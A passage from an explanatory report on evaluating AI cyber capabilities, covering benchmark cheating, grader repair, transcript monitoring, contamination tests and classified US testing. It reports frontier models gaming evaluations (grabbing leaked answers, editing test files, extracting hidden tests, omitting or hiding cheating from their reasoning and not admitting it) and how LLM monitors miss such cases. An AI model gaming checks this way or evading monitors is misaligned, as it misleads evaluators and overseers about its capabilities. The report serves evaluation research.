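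These are shares of all transcripts, including failures. If the models had passed 20 per cent of their attempts on CVE-Bench, 4.8 per cent of transcripts would be almost a quarter of the passes. The shares are also averages, and the rates differ between models. All five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from OpenAI's o4-mini and added 1 point to its score on 498 tasks. On Cybench, only GPT-5 (three cases) and o3 (one case) succeeded by searching online. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks, so repairing those tasks would remove much of the problem.

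Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. According to CAISI, all 14 models tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. Several models also edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the suite restores those files before grading.

### Attempted cheating in AISI's tests

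AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts attempts to cheat instead of successes. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid, whether or not the model intends to deceive. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), five models each made 475 runs without being prompted to cheat.

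The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports detected cheating attempts in 14.1 per cent of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent Wilson intervals would be 11.3 to 17.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 5.7 to 10.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. These two models therefore probably differ, but the gaps between the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and how often a model tried to cheat, and thinks that training methods matter a lot.

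AISI used a language model to monitor for cheating. The monitor read each run's full record of reasoning and actions, and labelled both the whole run and the individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by testing it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand. People may overlook the same subtle cases as the monitor, so this test could underestimate the misses. AISI describes its cheating rates as lower bounds, which is correct only if the monitor's remaining false alarms are fewer than the cases it missed.

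Asking the models what they had done was not a reliable alternative. They did not consistently acknowledge their actions, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Models that named the action often called it allowed, and AISI thinks they may sometimes have genuinely misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning did not reliably reveal cheating either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87 per cent of its cheating cases, because the model controls how much reasoning it writes. In 40 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

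AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge those results include no successful cheating, so a rate of 14 per cent does not mean that 14 per cent of the passes are false. AISI's rates can't be compared with CAISI's, because CAISI's table covers only successes and uses different suites and older models.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) makes the distinction between attempt and success more precise. Its audit method, HackDetect, checks whether a leaked answer was within the model's reach, whether the model used it, and whether this affected the score. The flag in the Cybench configuration file was within reach in every run of that task, but a model used it only if it read the file and submitted the flag. To estimate the effect on the score, the evaluator needs a comparison, such as the model's success rate with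 the file deleted.

Monitors also have to tell cheating apart from honest failure, since a model that is stuck tries many odd things. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) gave a small model and a version of Gemini the same 440 inputs to judge, and the more capable monitor distinguished the two better. The study counts an attempt to exploit the grader as a positive even if it didn't raise the score, because the monitor is meant to catch attempts. A monitor tuned this way will flag many runs whose scores are correct, so an evaluator shouldn't subtract its flags from the number of passes.

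### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluator who finds cheating has to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher detected cheating rate on METR's software tasks than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

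| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every 4.2 months, as AISI calculated from METR's earlier results, a factor of 24 corresponds to about 19 months of progress.

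Suppose a model makes ten attempts at one long task, with two honest successes, three honest failures and five attempts at cheating that the grader passes. Its success rate is 20 per cent if the cheating counts as failure, 40 per cent if the evaluator leaves it out, and 70 per cent if it counts as success. Counting the cheating as failure assumes that the model would never have succeeded without it, counting it as success assumes that it always would have, and leaving it out assumes that it would have succeeded as often as in the other five attempts. The last assumption is too favourable if a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, because the remaining attempts are then the ones that were going well. For METR, leaving out the cheating also removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

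METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, relying instead on the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared.

For security tests, it helps to ask whether the forbidden route would exist outside the test. An attacker can't look up a published solution for a flaw that nobody has reported, so a pass obtained that way should count as a failure. Flooding a server with data can cause an outage outside the test too. It is a false pass on a task about exploiting a particular flaw, but an evaluator could record it as a different capability. Counting all cheating as failure is a reasonable default for the main score, since it supports the claim that the model can do at least this much. A government worried about underestimating a model will also want the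 score under the other rules and the number of cheating attempts on each task.

### Repairing the graders

Zhu, Jin and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help builders find faulty tasks and graders before release. A grader that looks for a string should accept equivalent wordings and reject a reply that lists every possible answer. A state check should include every result that an honest solution could produce, and the required state should be too complex to reach by accident. Builders who use a model as a grader should have evidence that it agrees with people. They should also provide an automatic reference solution and keep the answers where the agent cannot reach them. The team applied the checklist to ten popular suites and found faults in the tasks of seven, in the grading of seven and in the reporting of all ten.

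*CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes how the benchmark's developers used the checklist for version 2.0. Three tasks require the agent to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The old grader checked only whether anything had contacted that server, so agents passed by contacting it directly. The developers noticed because an agent based on GPT-4o, a relatively weak model, kept passing a complex task. Once the server accepted traffic only from the application, success rates fell by up to 10 per cent.

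Another nine tasks require an attack that extracts information from a database by making it pause. The old grader looked for the pause command in the database's log, where it appears even if the database never executes it. The new grader requires data from a specific column, and success rates fell by up to 32.5 percentage points, going by the earlier paper by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, which describes the difference as absolute. The builders also repaired two tasks in which a failed login counted as success and one in which the agent could open an administrator's page without a password.

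Such repairs have limits. A false pass on a hard task is easy to notice when the agent is weak, but not when it is strong. A stricter check can also fail a valid attempt, for example if the agent extracts data from a different column than the one being checked. Checklists mostly cover mistakes that somebody has already made. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a further rule that CAISI added to its own version of CVE-Bench, under which an attempt fails if the model causes the required effect without exploiting the stated flaw. A server-state check can't enforce this rule, so a person or a model has to read the transcript.

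Graders that are too rigid deserve the same attention. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used language models to compare the instructions, reference solutions and graders of existing suites. On ScienceAgentBench, a suite of data-analysis tasks, its tool found 12 faults that the suite's builders confirmed, some of which made tasks impossible. An audit of 50 complex biology tasks cost less than $15. A security team could run such an audit on each new version of its suite.

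### Storing answers separately and planting canaries

The BrokenBench agent could steal the answers because they were on the computer that ran its container. Storing the answers on a separate machine prevents this, provided that the machine accepts no connection from the agent except to collect its submission. A password is not enough, as SWE-Lancer, a suite of paid programming jobs, shows. Its tests were in a password-protected archive, but agents could overwrite the archive without knowing the password, and Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100 per cent without solving anything.

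In a capture-the-flag task, the flag has to be somewhere in the target, so an evaluator can't put it completely out of the model's reach, but can generate a new one for each attempt, as CVE-Bench 2.0 does with its secrets. A flag copied from the internet then no longer works. Because the secrets are generated from a seed, a second evaluator can regenerate them. But a model can still find the method in a published walkthrough, which is one reason CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and restricts internet access in its cyber tests.

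A canary is a random string that the evaluator hides where an honest solver has no reason to look, for example beside the answers on the host. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that nobody should trust the score if the agent reproduces the string. Canaries are easy to plant and produce clear evidence, but they catch only an agent that finds the string and repeats it. An agent that reads the file and submits only the answer goes undetected unless the evaluator also logs who opened the file. A canary inside the target network is less useful, because a thorough attacker may find it without cheating. Evaluators also plant canaries in published test items to find out whether a model has trained on them.

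### Reading the transcripts

Many of these methods still require a person or a model to read the transcript. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that a score gained by subverting the measurement can look the same as an honest one, so only the transcript can show the difference. But a single attempt can run to tens of millions of tokens, and people can't read hundreds of such transcripts in full.

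CAISI began with reviewer models that flagged too much, had people check the flags, and then refined the criteria. It combined several reviewer models because each made occasional mistakes. The reviewers became much more reliable when they could compare each attempt with the intended solution. Clearer rules in the task prompt also reduced false alarms. Some old rules had been too broad. For example, one forbade looking up any additional information, even though CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target's source code.

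*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic scanners for four faults: access to answers, broken tools, tasks that a model can pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. On 742 transcripts from suites that included CVE-Bench, the scanners found real faults in five widely used suites, including some faults that people would probably have missed in a random check. The scanners also missed some faults, and their performance varied a lot between suites, types of fault and models. The human reviewers could see the scanners' output when they labelled these transcripts, so they may have been less likely to notice faults the scanners had missed.

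The team also calculated how many transcripts a reviewer needs to read. Suppose 5 per cent contain a fault and a reviewer notices 80 per cent of faults. The chance of finding none in 75 transcripts is (1 − 0.05 × 0.8)^75, or about 5 per cent, so a reviewer who finds nothing in 75 transcripts can conclude that a fault rate of 5 per cent or more is unlikely. With a scanner that detects only half of the faults, the same conclusion requires about 120 transcripts. Ruling out a rate of 0.3 per cent, which CAISI found on Cybench, would take a human reviewer about 1,250. An evaluator with fewer transcripts than that should first read every pass on the hardest tasks, where a few false passes change the score most.

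Transcripts also reveal false failures. Mohl and colleagues cite an AISI review of 6,390 transcripts in which one model had used the submission tool to refuse about 30 per cent of the tasks. The grader had recorded those refusals as failed attempts.

### How often model graders agree with people

The fraud and data-leakage strand of the International Network's joint exercise compared model graders with human annotators. Two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two other models, C and D, graded whether the agents had behaved safely, and the annotators labelled the same attempts. Depending on the language, model C's grades differed from the annotators' labels on 15 to 36 per cent of attempts, and model D's on 23 to 41 per cent.

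If the judge and the annotator each passed about half of the attempts, they would agree on about half by chance, and Cohen's kappa would range from 0.28 to 0.70 for model C and from 0.18 to 0.54 for model D. The best pair of models that Al-Kaswan and colleagues used to mark capture-the-flag checkpoints reached a kappa of 0.72.

The judges were usually more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. For example, the judges classified a request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the annotators failed it for partial compliance, but some judges passed it. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Model D's developer says the model supports only English.

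These figures show that an evaluator can't assume a model grader is accurate just because it was accurate in another language or on another task. They don't directly measure how well a model can grade an intrusion, because the judges assessed whether behaviour was safe, a question on which the annotators sometimes disagreed. A checkpoint such as gaining control of a machine leaves less room for interpretation. The results also come from a single run for each combination of agent and language.

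An evaluator can measure a model grader's errors by having people grade a random sample of attempts without seeing the model's marks. Suppose the model passes 25 per cent of the attempts that people fail, and fails 5 per cent of those that people pass. If it passes 40 per cent of all attempts, the corrected pass rate is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25 − 0.05), or about 21 per cent. The correction widens the confidence interval by more than 40 per cent, even before the evaluator allows for uncertainty in the two error rates. With errors this large, it may be better to have people grade all the attempts, or to replace part of the rubric with a check that a program can make.

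## Keeping tests secret, current and comparable

Even a perfect grader records a pass when a model repeats a solution it saw in training. Developers train models on large parts of the internet, so the tasks in a public suite such as ExploitBench, and articles on how to solve them, are likely to end up in the training data eventually. AISI lowers this risk by keeping The Last Ones private, but then outsiders can't look for faults in the range or repeat the test. Evaluators can also replace old tasks every year, but then scores from different years are hard to compare.

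### Splitting tasks by date

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date on which its training data end. If the model does better on tasks from before its cutoff than on later ones, it may have learned the older solutions. This comparison needs many dated tasks. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects, all disclosed between January 2017 and 21 April 2025. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs many random inputs and records which inputs cause crashes. Of these flaws, 1,368 came from an existing collection, and the team added 139 newer ones, partly to allow a test for such contamination.

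For each flaw, the team searched the project's history for the change that stopped the crash, which gave it the versions just before and after the repair. GPT-4.1 turned the programmers' note on the repair into a short description. The team dropped duplicates, flaws with uninformative notes, and flaws it could not reproduce. The agent receives the description and the unrepaired code, typically more than 1,000 files, and must write an input that crashes the unrepaired code but not the repaired version. The second condition stops the grader from accepting a crash with a different cause.

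The table compares four models' success rates on flaws disclosed before and after their cutoffs. The intervals in the last column combine the Wilson intervals for each model's two rates.

| Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Fall in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 | −0.6 (−9.2 to 5.1) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 | 4.1 (−1.2 to 7.3) |
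| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 | −0.2 (−6.8 to 3.8) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 | −0.4 (−4.7 to 1.6) |

Wang and colleagues found no significant difference for any of the four and concluded that contamination has limited impact. But with so few newer flaws, the test could easily have missed a large effect. If contamination had doubled GPT-4.1's success rate on the older flaws, a comparison with 142 newer ones would have detected it less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better on the newer flaws, but the interval for the difference still includes a fall of 5 points, about two-fifths of its score on the older ones. Contamination could be called negligible only if the whole interval lay below a limit set in advance.

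Newer flaws may also be harder or easier than older ones. OSS-Fuzz has run since 2016 and may have found the easy flaws in a project first, in which case scores would fall after the cutoff even without contamination. If newer flaws are easier, scores could stay level despite contamination. An evaluator can check for a difference in difficulty by testing an older model whose cutoff precedes both groups of flaws. Any gap between that model's scores on the two groups must come from difficulty or chance.

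The team also argued that low scores are evidence against memorisation. The best result at the time was 22 per cent, on a subset of 300 flaws. This argument weakens as scores rise. The date split also stops working for models trained on data from after April 2025, because the test contains few or no flaws newer than that data.

### Rewriting tasks without changing the solution

A tester who can't get newer tasks can disguise the old ones. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) wrote Evolve-CTF, a program that turns one capture-the-flag task into a family of 24 versions, including the original. It can rename everything in the task's code, add loops, conditions and functions that never affect the result, add meaningless comments, or do all of these. It can also run the code through an obfuscator, which encrypts text and compresses the program. The same attack works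 on every version, which is checked automatically using the reference solution.

The team made families of versions from 16 Python tasks, two from Cybench and 14 from InterCode, and tested 13 configurations of nine models, with five runs per version. Renaming alone made little difference. With one kind of redundant code added, the models succeeded in at least 81 per cent of runs. With all four kinds, success fell to 64 per cent, or 56 per cent when everything was also renamed. On obfuscated versions, the models succeeded in between 23 and 29 per cent of runs.

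The small effect of renaming is evidence that the models did not depend on recognising familiar names, but they may still have seen the tasks before, because a model that remembers how to solve a task can use the same method on the renamed version. To detect this, a test builder has to change the solution as well, which usually changes the difficulty.

The large drops in performance don't establish contamination either. Models made many more tool calls on the heavily altered versions, and some tried to write programs to undo the obfuscation, so these versions take extra work even for a model that has never seen the original. Only changes that a person would hardly notice, such as new names, are a fair test of memory. The team also picked tasks that strong models could already solve reliably, and success on hard tasks that models solve only occasionally might depend much more on memory.

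*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) kept the tasks the same but added an instruction to the prompt telling the agent not to use anything it already knew about the task. Across two models and 180 tasks, the number solved fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, which the paper attributes largely to contamination. This is a weak test because a model can't necessarily set aside what it has learned, and it may also hold back general knowledge that it could legitimately use. The drop could also be due to chance, since two independent samples of this size would differ by at least that much about one time in ten if the instruction had no effect.

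### Comparing public and private tasks

The same team compared 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, a public suite of old competition problems, with tasks from five competitions that were still running. Three models from 2024 and 2025 solved 14.4 per cent of the public tasks and 6.3 per cent of the live ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that contamination may have contributed to the gap, but the live tasks may simply be harder. Competitions record how many teams solve each problem, so a fairer comparison would match old and new problems solved by similar shares of teams.

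The comparison is more convincing when the same people build both sets in the same way and assign items to them at random. WMDP's private questions don't meet this standard because the builders had set them aside as sensitive. Neither do the V8 flaws that OpenAI assembled to check Astra's ExploitBench score, which are newer than the originals.

Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that a model can also improve its scores by training on the format of security tests, such as the usual structure of a capture-the-flag task, without seeing any of the items. Comparing scores on public and private tasks would not reveal this, because both would rise together on tasks in that format. The hypothesis is untested, but it is a reason to vary the format as well as the items.

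### When models run out of hard tasks

Secrecy doesn't prevent saturation, where the best models score too high for the suite to separate them. On the common scale that AISI and CAISI used for Kimi K3, equal improvements add less to the score as it nears 100 per cent. A model that starts at 50 per cent rises to 91 with the first 400 points, 99 with the next 400 and 99.9 with the 400 after that. The last gain is less than one percentage point, so a single faulty task in a suite of 100 can change the score by more.

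*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which observes that evaluations meant to last for years now saturate in months. It also quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, who calls the public cyber tests "totally saturated" and says his agents beat all of them within four weeks. Slater sells AI-based attack testing, so he has an interest in the claim, but some results support it, such as Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. Honarvar's team also found three InterCode tasks so easy that nearly every model solved every version.

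Other public suites can still measure improvement. ExploitGym gives agents an input that triggers a flaw and asks for a working attack. According to Siddik's survey *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), the best results as of July 2026 were 157 of its 898 tasks for Claude Mythos Preview (17 per cent) and 120 for GPT-5.5 (13 per cent). Both models are older than Astra, so the best achievable score may already be higher.

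A perfect score on a saturated suite is still evidence that a model can do at least the tasks in that suite, if contamination and cheating can be ruled out. The suite can also still separate weaker models, as ExploitBench does with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

### Renewing the tasks

Security tests also become outdated as the software they use changes. Abdelnabi and colleagues recall that researchers relied on intrusion-detection data from the 1990s for more than a decade, although the data were obsolete within two years. The team proposes updating tasks as companies patch and replace their systems, much as a statistics office updates the basket of goods in a consumer price index as people's purchases change. New tasks could come from regular competitions, databases of newly disclosed flaws, or agents that search current software for flaws and turn what they find into tasks. The last method risks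 circularity, because a model may write tasks that suit models like itself.

The comparison with a price index is imperfect. Statistics offices use household surveys to weight prices by how much people spend on items such as bread and rent. Nobody has a similar survey of the skills that attackers use, so the choice and weighting of security tasks would remain a matter of judgement. A government may also care more about a rare attack that could shut down a hospital than about a typical one.

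#### Real targets

Irregular's FrontierCyber tests models on real systems rather than prepared tasks. According to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key*, a model gets a goal and a starting point on a phone, database, hosted service or network with its normal defences. Irregular plants no flaws, so there is no published solution to memorise, but nobody knows beforehand whether a solution exists.

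Irregular therefore predicts the difficulty of each challenge before any model tries it, and sorts the challenges into four bands from Easy to Elite. The prediction depends on the programming language, how much of the code the model can see, how thoroughly people have searched the system, how often they have found flaws in it, the number of steps an attack would need and the strength of the defences. Irregular then checks the predictions against the results. If models fail most of the Easy challenges and pass the Hard ones, the predictions are wrong. Irregular can't detect this from one challenge, so it judges capability across the whole set.

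Models get partial credit for finding a real flaw or building part of an attack. Irregular detects this progress by hiding markers in the systems. For instance, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone. A browser shouldn't reveal which apps are installed, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's restrictions.

Each evaluation belongs to a snapshot, which records the exact challenges, system versions, goals, scoring rules and time. Freezing the software keeps the target the same, but information about its flaws can still spread. If a flaw was secret in June and somebody has published it by September, a model with recent training data or internet access can look up what an earlier model had to discover. Irregular therefore compares scores only within one snapshot at one time. An outsider can't reproduce a June score in September,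 even with the same files, and every flaw that a model finds and Irregular discloses leaves fewer unknown flaws to test with. FrontierCyber is well suited to showing that a model can find unknown flaws, but much less suited to measuring a trend over several years. Help Net Security reports that models have already found unknown flaws in several live systems.

#### Live competitions

CTFusion, the system that Lee and colleagues used, enters agents in live competitions. All the agents share one account, because creating a team for each would distort the rankings. A program between the agents and the competition records each agent's progress separately, so that no agent can see that another has already solved a task. The program forwards only the first correct flag for each task to the competition.

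Test material is plentiful. One website listed 192 online competitions between January and August 2025, and 45 of them used the software that CTFusion supports. Human teams attempt the same tasks at the same time, which provides a human comparison for every score. But competitions differ in difficulty, so only agents that took part in the same one can be compared fairly. Participants also publish solutions soon after a competition ends, so a second evaluator cannot repeat the test under the original conditions.

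### Linking an old version to a new one

Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest combining a stable set of tasks for long-term comparison with a live set that changes. Tasks shared between successive versions also make it possible to link their scores. Suppose two versions of a suite have 100 tasks each and share 40 of them. A model scores 60 per cent on the old version and 45 per cent on the new one, but 60 per cent on the shared tasks both times. The other 60 tasks must therefore account for the fall. The model solved 60 per cent of the tasks that the builders removed and only 35 per cent of those that replaced them, so the new tasks are harder.

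The evaluator can then estimate how a model that attempted only the new version would have scored on the old one. The first model's 60 per cent on the old version corresponds to log-odds of 0.41, and its 45 per cent on the new version to −0.20, so the new version is harder by 0.61. If a second model scores 70 per cent on the new version, adding 0.61 to its log-odds gives about 81 per cent on the old one. Adding the 15-point difference directly would give 85 per cent, and would put a model that scored 90 per cent on the new version above 100. Using one shift for the whole suite is only an approximation, and an item response model would estimate each task's difficulty separately. It is better to run several models on both versions, since any one model may have unusual strengths.

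The inference can fail in several ways:

- The model may have trained on the old tasks. It would then do well on the shared and removed tasks and badly on the replacements, exactly as in the example, although the replacements are no harder for a model that has seen none of them.
- The shared tasks may differ from the rest. If all 40 are about web flaws, a stable score on them says little about a change in the model's cryptography.
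- The shared tasks may be too easy or too hard. If a model solves all of them both times, it could have improved a great deal without any change in that score.
- There may be too few of them. With ten shared tasks and one attempt at each, a score of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 15 points.
- The scaffold, the token budget or the network policy may have changed between the versions, which can alter the score on shared tasks and new tasks by different amounts.

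Contamination is the most serious of these problems because it produces the same pattern as harder replacement tasks. In both cases, a newer model scores higher on the tasks shared with the old version than on the replacements. Evaluators can distinguish the two by testing a model with a training cutoff before the old version's release. If it scores 30 per cent on the shared tasks and 12 per cent on the replacements, the replacements are harder. If it scores 30 per cent on both, the newer model had probably learned the shared tasks. Evaluators therefore need access to old models as well as old tasks, and should keep the shared tasks private where they can.

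### Letting outsiders check a secret test

Outsiders don't need to see every item to check a secret test, but each method leaves them something to take on trust.

| Method | What outsiders can check | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral body keeps the items and runs every model | That all models took the same test under the same rules | The quality of the items and the competence of the body |
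| The builder publishes a random sample of the items | Wording, answers and grading, and whether models do equally well on public and private items | That the sample is random and the rest is as good |
| Two institutes run the same suite separately | Whether the score depends on who runs the test | The suite itself, since both would inherit its faults |
| The builder publishes a checksum now and the items when they retire | That nobody changed the items after seeing the results | The score, until the items are public |

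NIST has started a programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), that tests models on data that are not publicly accessible. Data owners submit the data with a meaningful task, developers submit their models, and NIST supplies the isolated test environment and common metrics and scoring, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. This avoids sending secret items to a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer could record them. AITE is voluntary, and its first tasks, due to start in August 2026, involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. It could serve as a template for cyber tests, but it doesn't yet test security capabilities.

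Releasing a public sample takes little effort, but the sample can become contaminated while the private items stay clean. A growing gap between scores on the two would be useful evidence of contamination, and the builder would then need to release a new sample to maintain the check on quality.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI is closest to the third method, though they published one set of results rather than two independent ones. Two runs would help more if each institute wrote its own grader and they compared marks only afterwards. The value of the check also depends on whether both institutes can publish their findings. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 2026) reported that CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials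 told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could mute the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

### The classified American process

The United States has gone furthest in keeping tests secret. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*), President Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The process must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".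 They had 60 days, until 1 August according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It expressly creates no licensing requirement. IAPS, a policy institute, pointed out that the order doesn't specify which factors determine the threshold or how much the public will learn about them.

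The White House announced on 3 August that its framework for testing AI models was ready. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say whether a company took part. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the company had submitted Astra and called the process productive.

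The non-profit Protect Democracy sued in September to obtain the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon handed over 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). It later declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

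It is reasonable to keep the tasks secret, because publishing them would contaminate them and some may describe attacks that still work. Semafor's *View* adds that a government would want to keep early knowledge of a new model's capabilities private anyway, because it has strategic value, and that the science of testing is too young for there to be much to hide. But a government can protect the tasks without withholding everything else.

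De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes following export control, where governments have published thresholds, such as the key length of an encryption product, but classified their methods of assessment. The analogy is limited because anyone can count the bits in a key, but a developer can learn almost nothing from a threshold of 60 per cent on a secret test. De Mooy also suggests a separate public screen, based on computing power or listed capabilities, which would partly solve this because developers would know when to expect a review. However, developers could be tempted to tune a model to stay just below a public threshold.

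The government could publish the capabilities it tests, the number of tasks and attempts, the token budget, the graders' error rates and the width of the confidence intervals without revealing any tasks. It could also have a second team with security clearance rerun the tests and publish whether the scores agreed. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the process would give the same model the same designation twice.

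## Whether the scores measure security capability

If the American agencies reran their classified tests and got the same scores, they would still have to show that the scores support the decisions based on them. A test shows what a model did on certain items. Concluding from this that the model could help criminals steal customer records takes several further inferences, each of which needs its own evidence.

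### From a score to a claim

If a model succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts at 40 tasks like the online shop, an evaluator must rely on five premises to conclude that the model would make thefts of customer data more common.

| Premise | In this example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The items cover the capability | The 40 tasks contain the kinds of flaw that real shops have | Experts compare the tasks with a list of skills and with records of real intrusions |
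| The grader is right | A pass means that the model read another customer's record through the flaw | Transcript reviews and measured error rates |
| The sample is large enough | The 60 per cent is not luck in the choice of tasks | A confidence interval for generalized accuracy |
| The test conditions resemble use | Real shops have no important defence that the tasks lack | Tests on real systems, and people attempting the same tasks |
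| The capability matters for the outcome | Thieves lack this skill, and little else stands in their way | Trials and incident records |

If the evaluator is 90 per cent sure of each of the five premises, and the premises are independent, she can be only 59 per cent sure that all of them are true. More attempts won't help much, because they affect her confidence only in the third premise.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to document whether a suite measures the capability directly, is conceptually related to it, or predicts an outcome of interest. The shop tasks measure web exploitation directly, while questions about web flaws are only conceptually related to it. To connect scores on those questions to web exploitation, the evaluator needs expert judgement and an account of how an attacker would use the model.

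A narrower claim is easier to defend. As with Kimi K3, AISI limited its conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended networks. That limit accounts for most of the differences between The Last Ones and a real company. By contrast, OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a claim that a model has reached it depends heavily on the first and fourth premises.

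### Whether the items cover the capability

To check coverage, the evaluator can ask security professionals who didn't write the tasks to match them separately to a list of skills. Skills that nobody matches to a task are gaps. The evaluator can also compare the tasks with incident records. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations in the National Cyber Security Centre's latest annual report began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote service. A suite of capture-the-flag tasks may cover attacks on applications and services well, but it usually leaves out phishing because it has no employees to deceive.

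The tasks a benchmark leaves out can change the verdict on a model. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) combined existing and new suites. Their company's model alias1 solved 67 per cent of a basic set of capture-the-flag tasks, 31 per cent of Cybench and 22 per cent of the tasks on industrial and mobile robots. Most of the six robot tasks it solved were simple, such as using a default password. An evaluator who ran only the basic set would have had no reason to suspect that the model did so much worse on the robot tasks.

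Scoring methods can also narrow what a suite measures. The International Network warns that evaluators who decide to grade automatically are drawn towards whatever a machine can score easily. DefenderBench, the toolkit by Zhang and colleagues, includes a task in which models repair flawed code, and a program scores each repair by its similarity to the programmers' own. Most of the programmers' repairs change very little, so an agent that returns the flawed code untouched scores 83.2, higher than all 21 models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest looking for a measure better suited to small changes.

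### Comparing models with people

A success rate of 10 per cent may be poor or remarkable, depending on how people do on the same tasks. The International Network therefore recommends statistically robust human baselines, but few security suites have any human baseline. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for The Last Ones, but nobody has published a measured time for a group of experts.

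Competitions provide measured baselines, but the comparison can depend on when it is made. Alias Robotics, which also built CAIBench, describes in *Case Studies* how its agent, CAI, performed in a competition about attacks on industrial systems. CAI earned its first 10,000 points at 1,846 an hour, against an average of 1,347 for the five best human teams, and briefly held first place between the seventh and eighth hours. It solved 32 of the 34 challenges before the company paused it after 24 hours, and it finished sixth. The top three human teams solved 33. The pause may have lowered CAI's final rank, and this is a vendor's account of its own product.

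The choice of people to compare a model with also matters. Competition teams have practised this kind of puzzle, so most professionals would find their results hard to match. If the worry is that a model turns beginners into capable attackers, the evaluator needs to know what beginners achieve without it.

### Whether knowledge scores predict agentic scores

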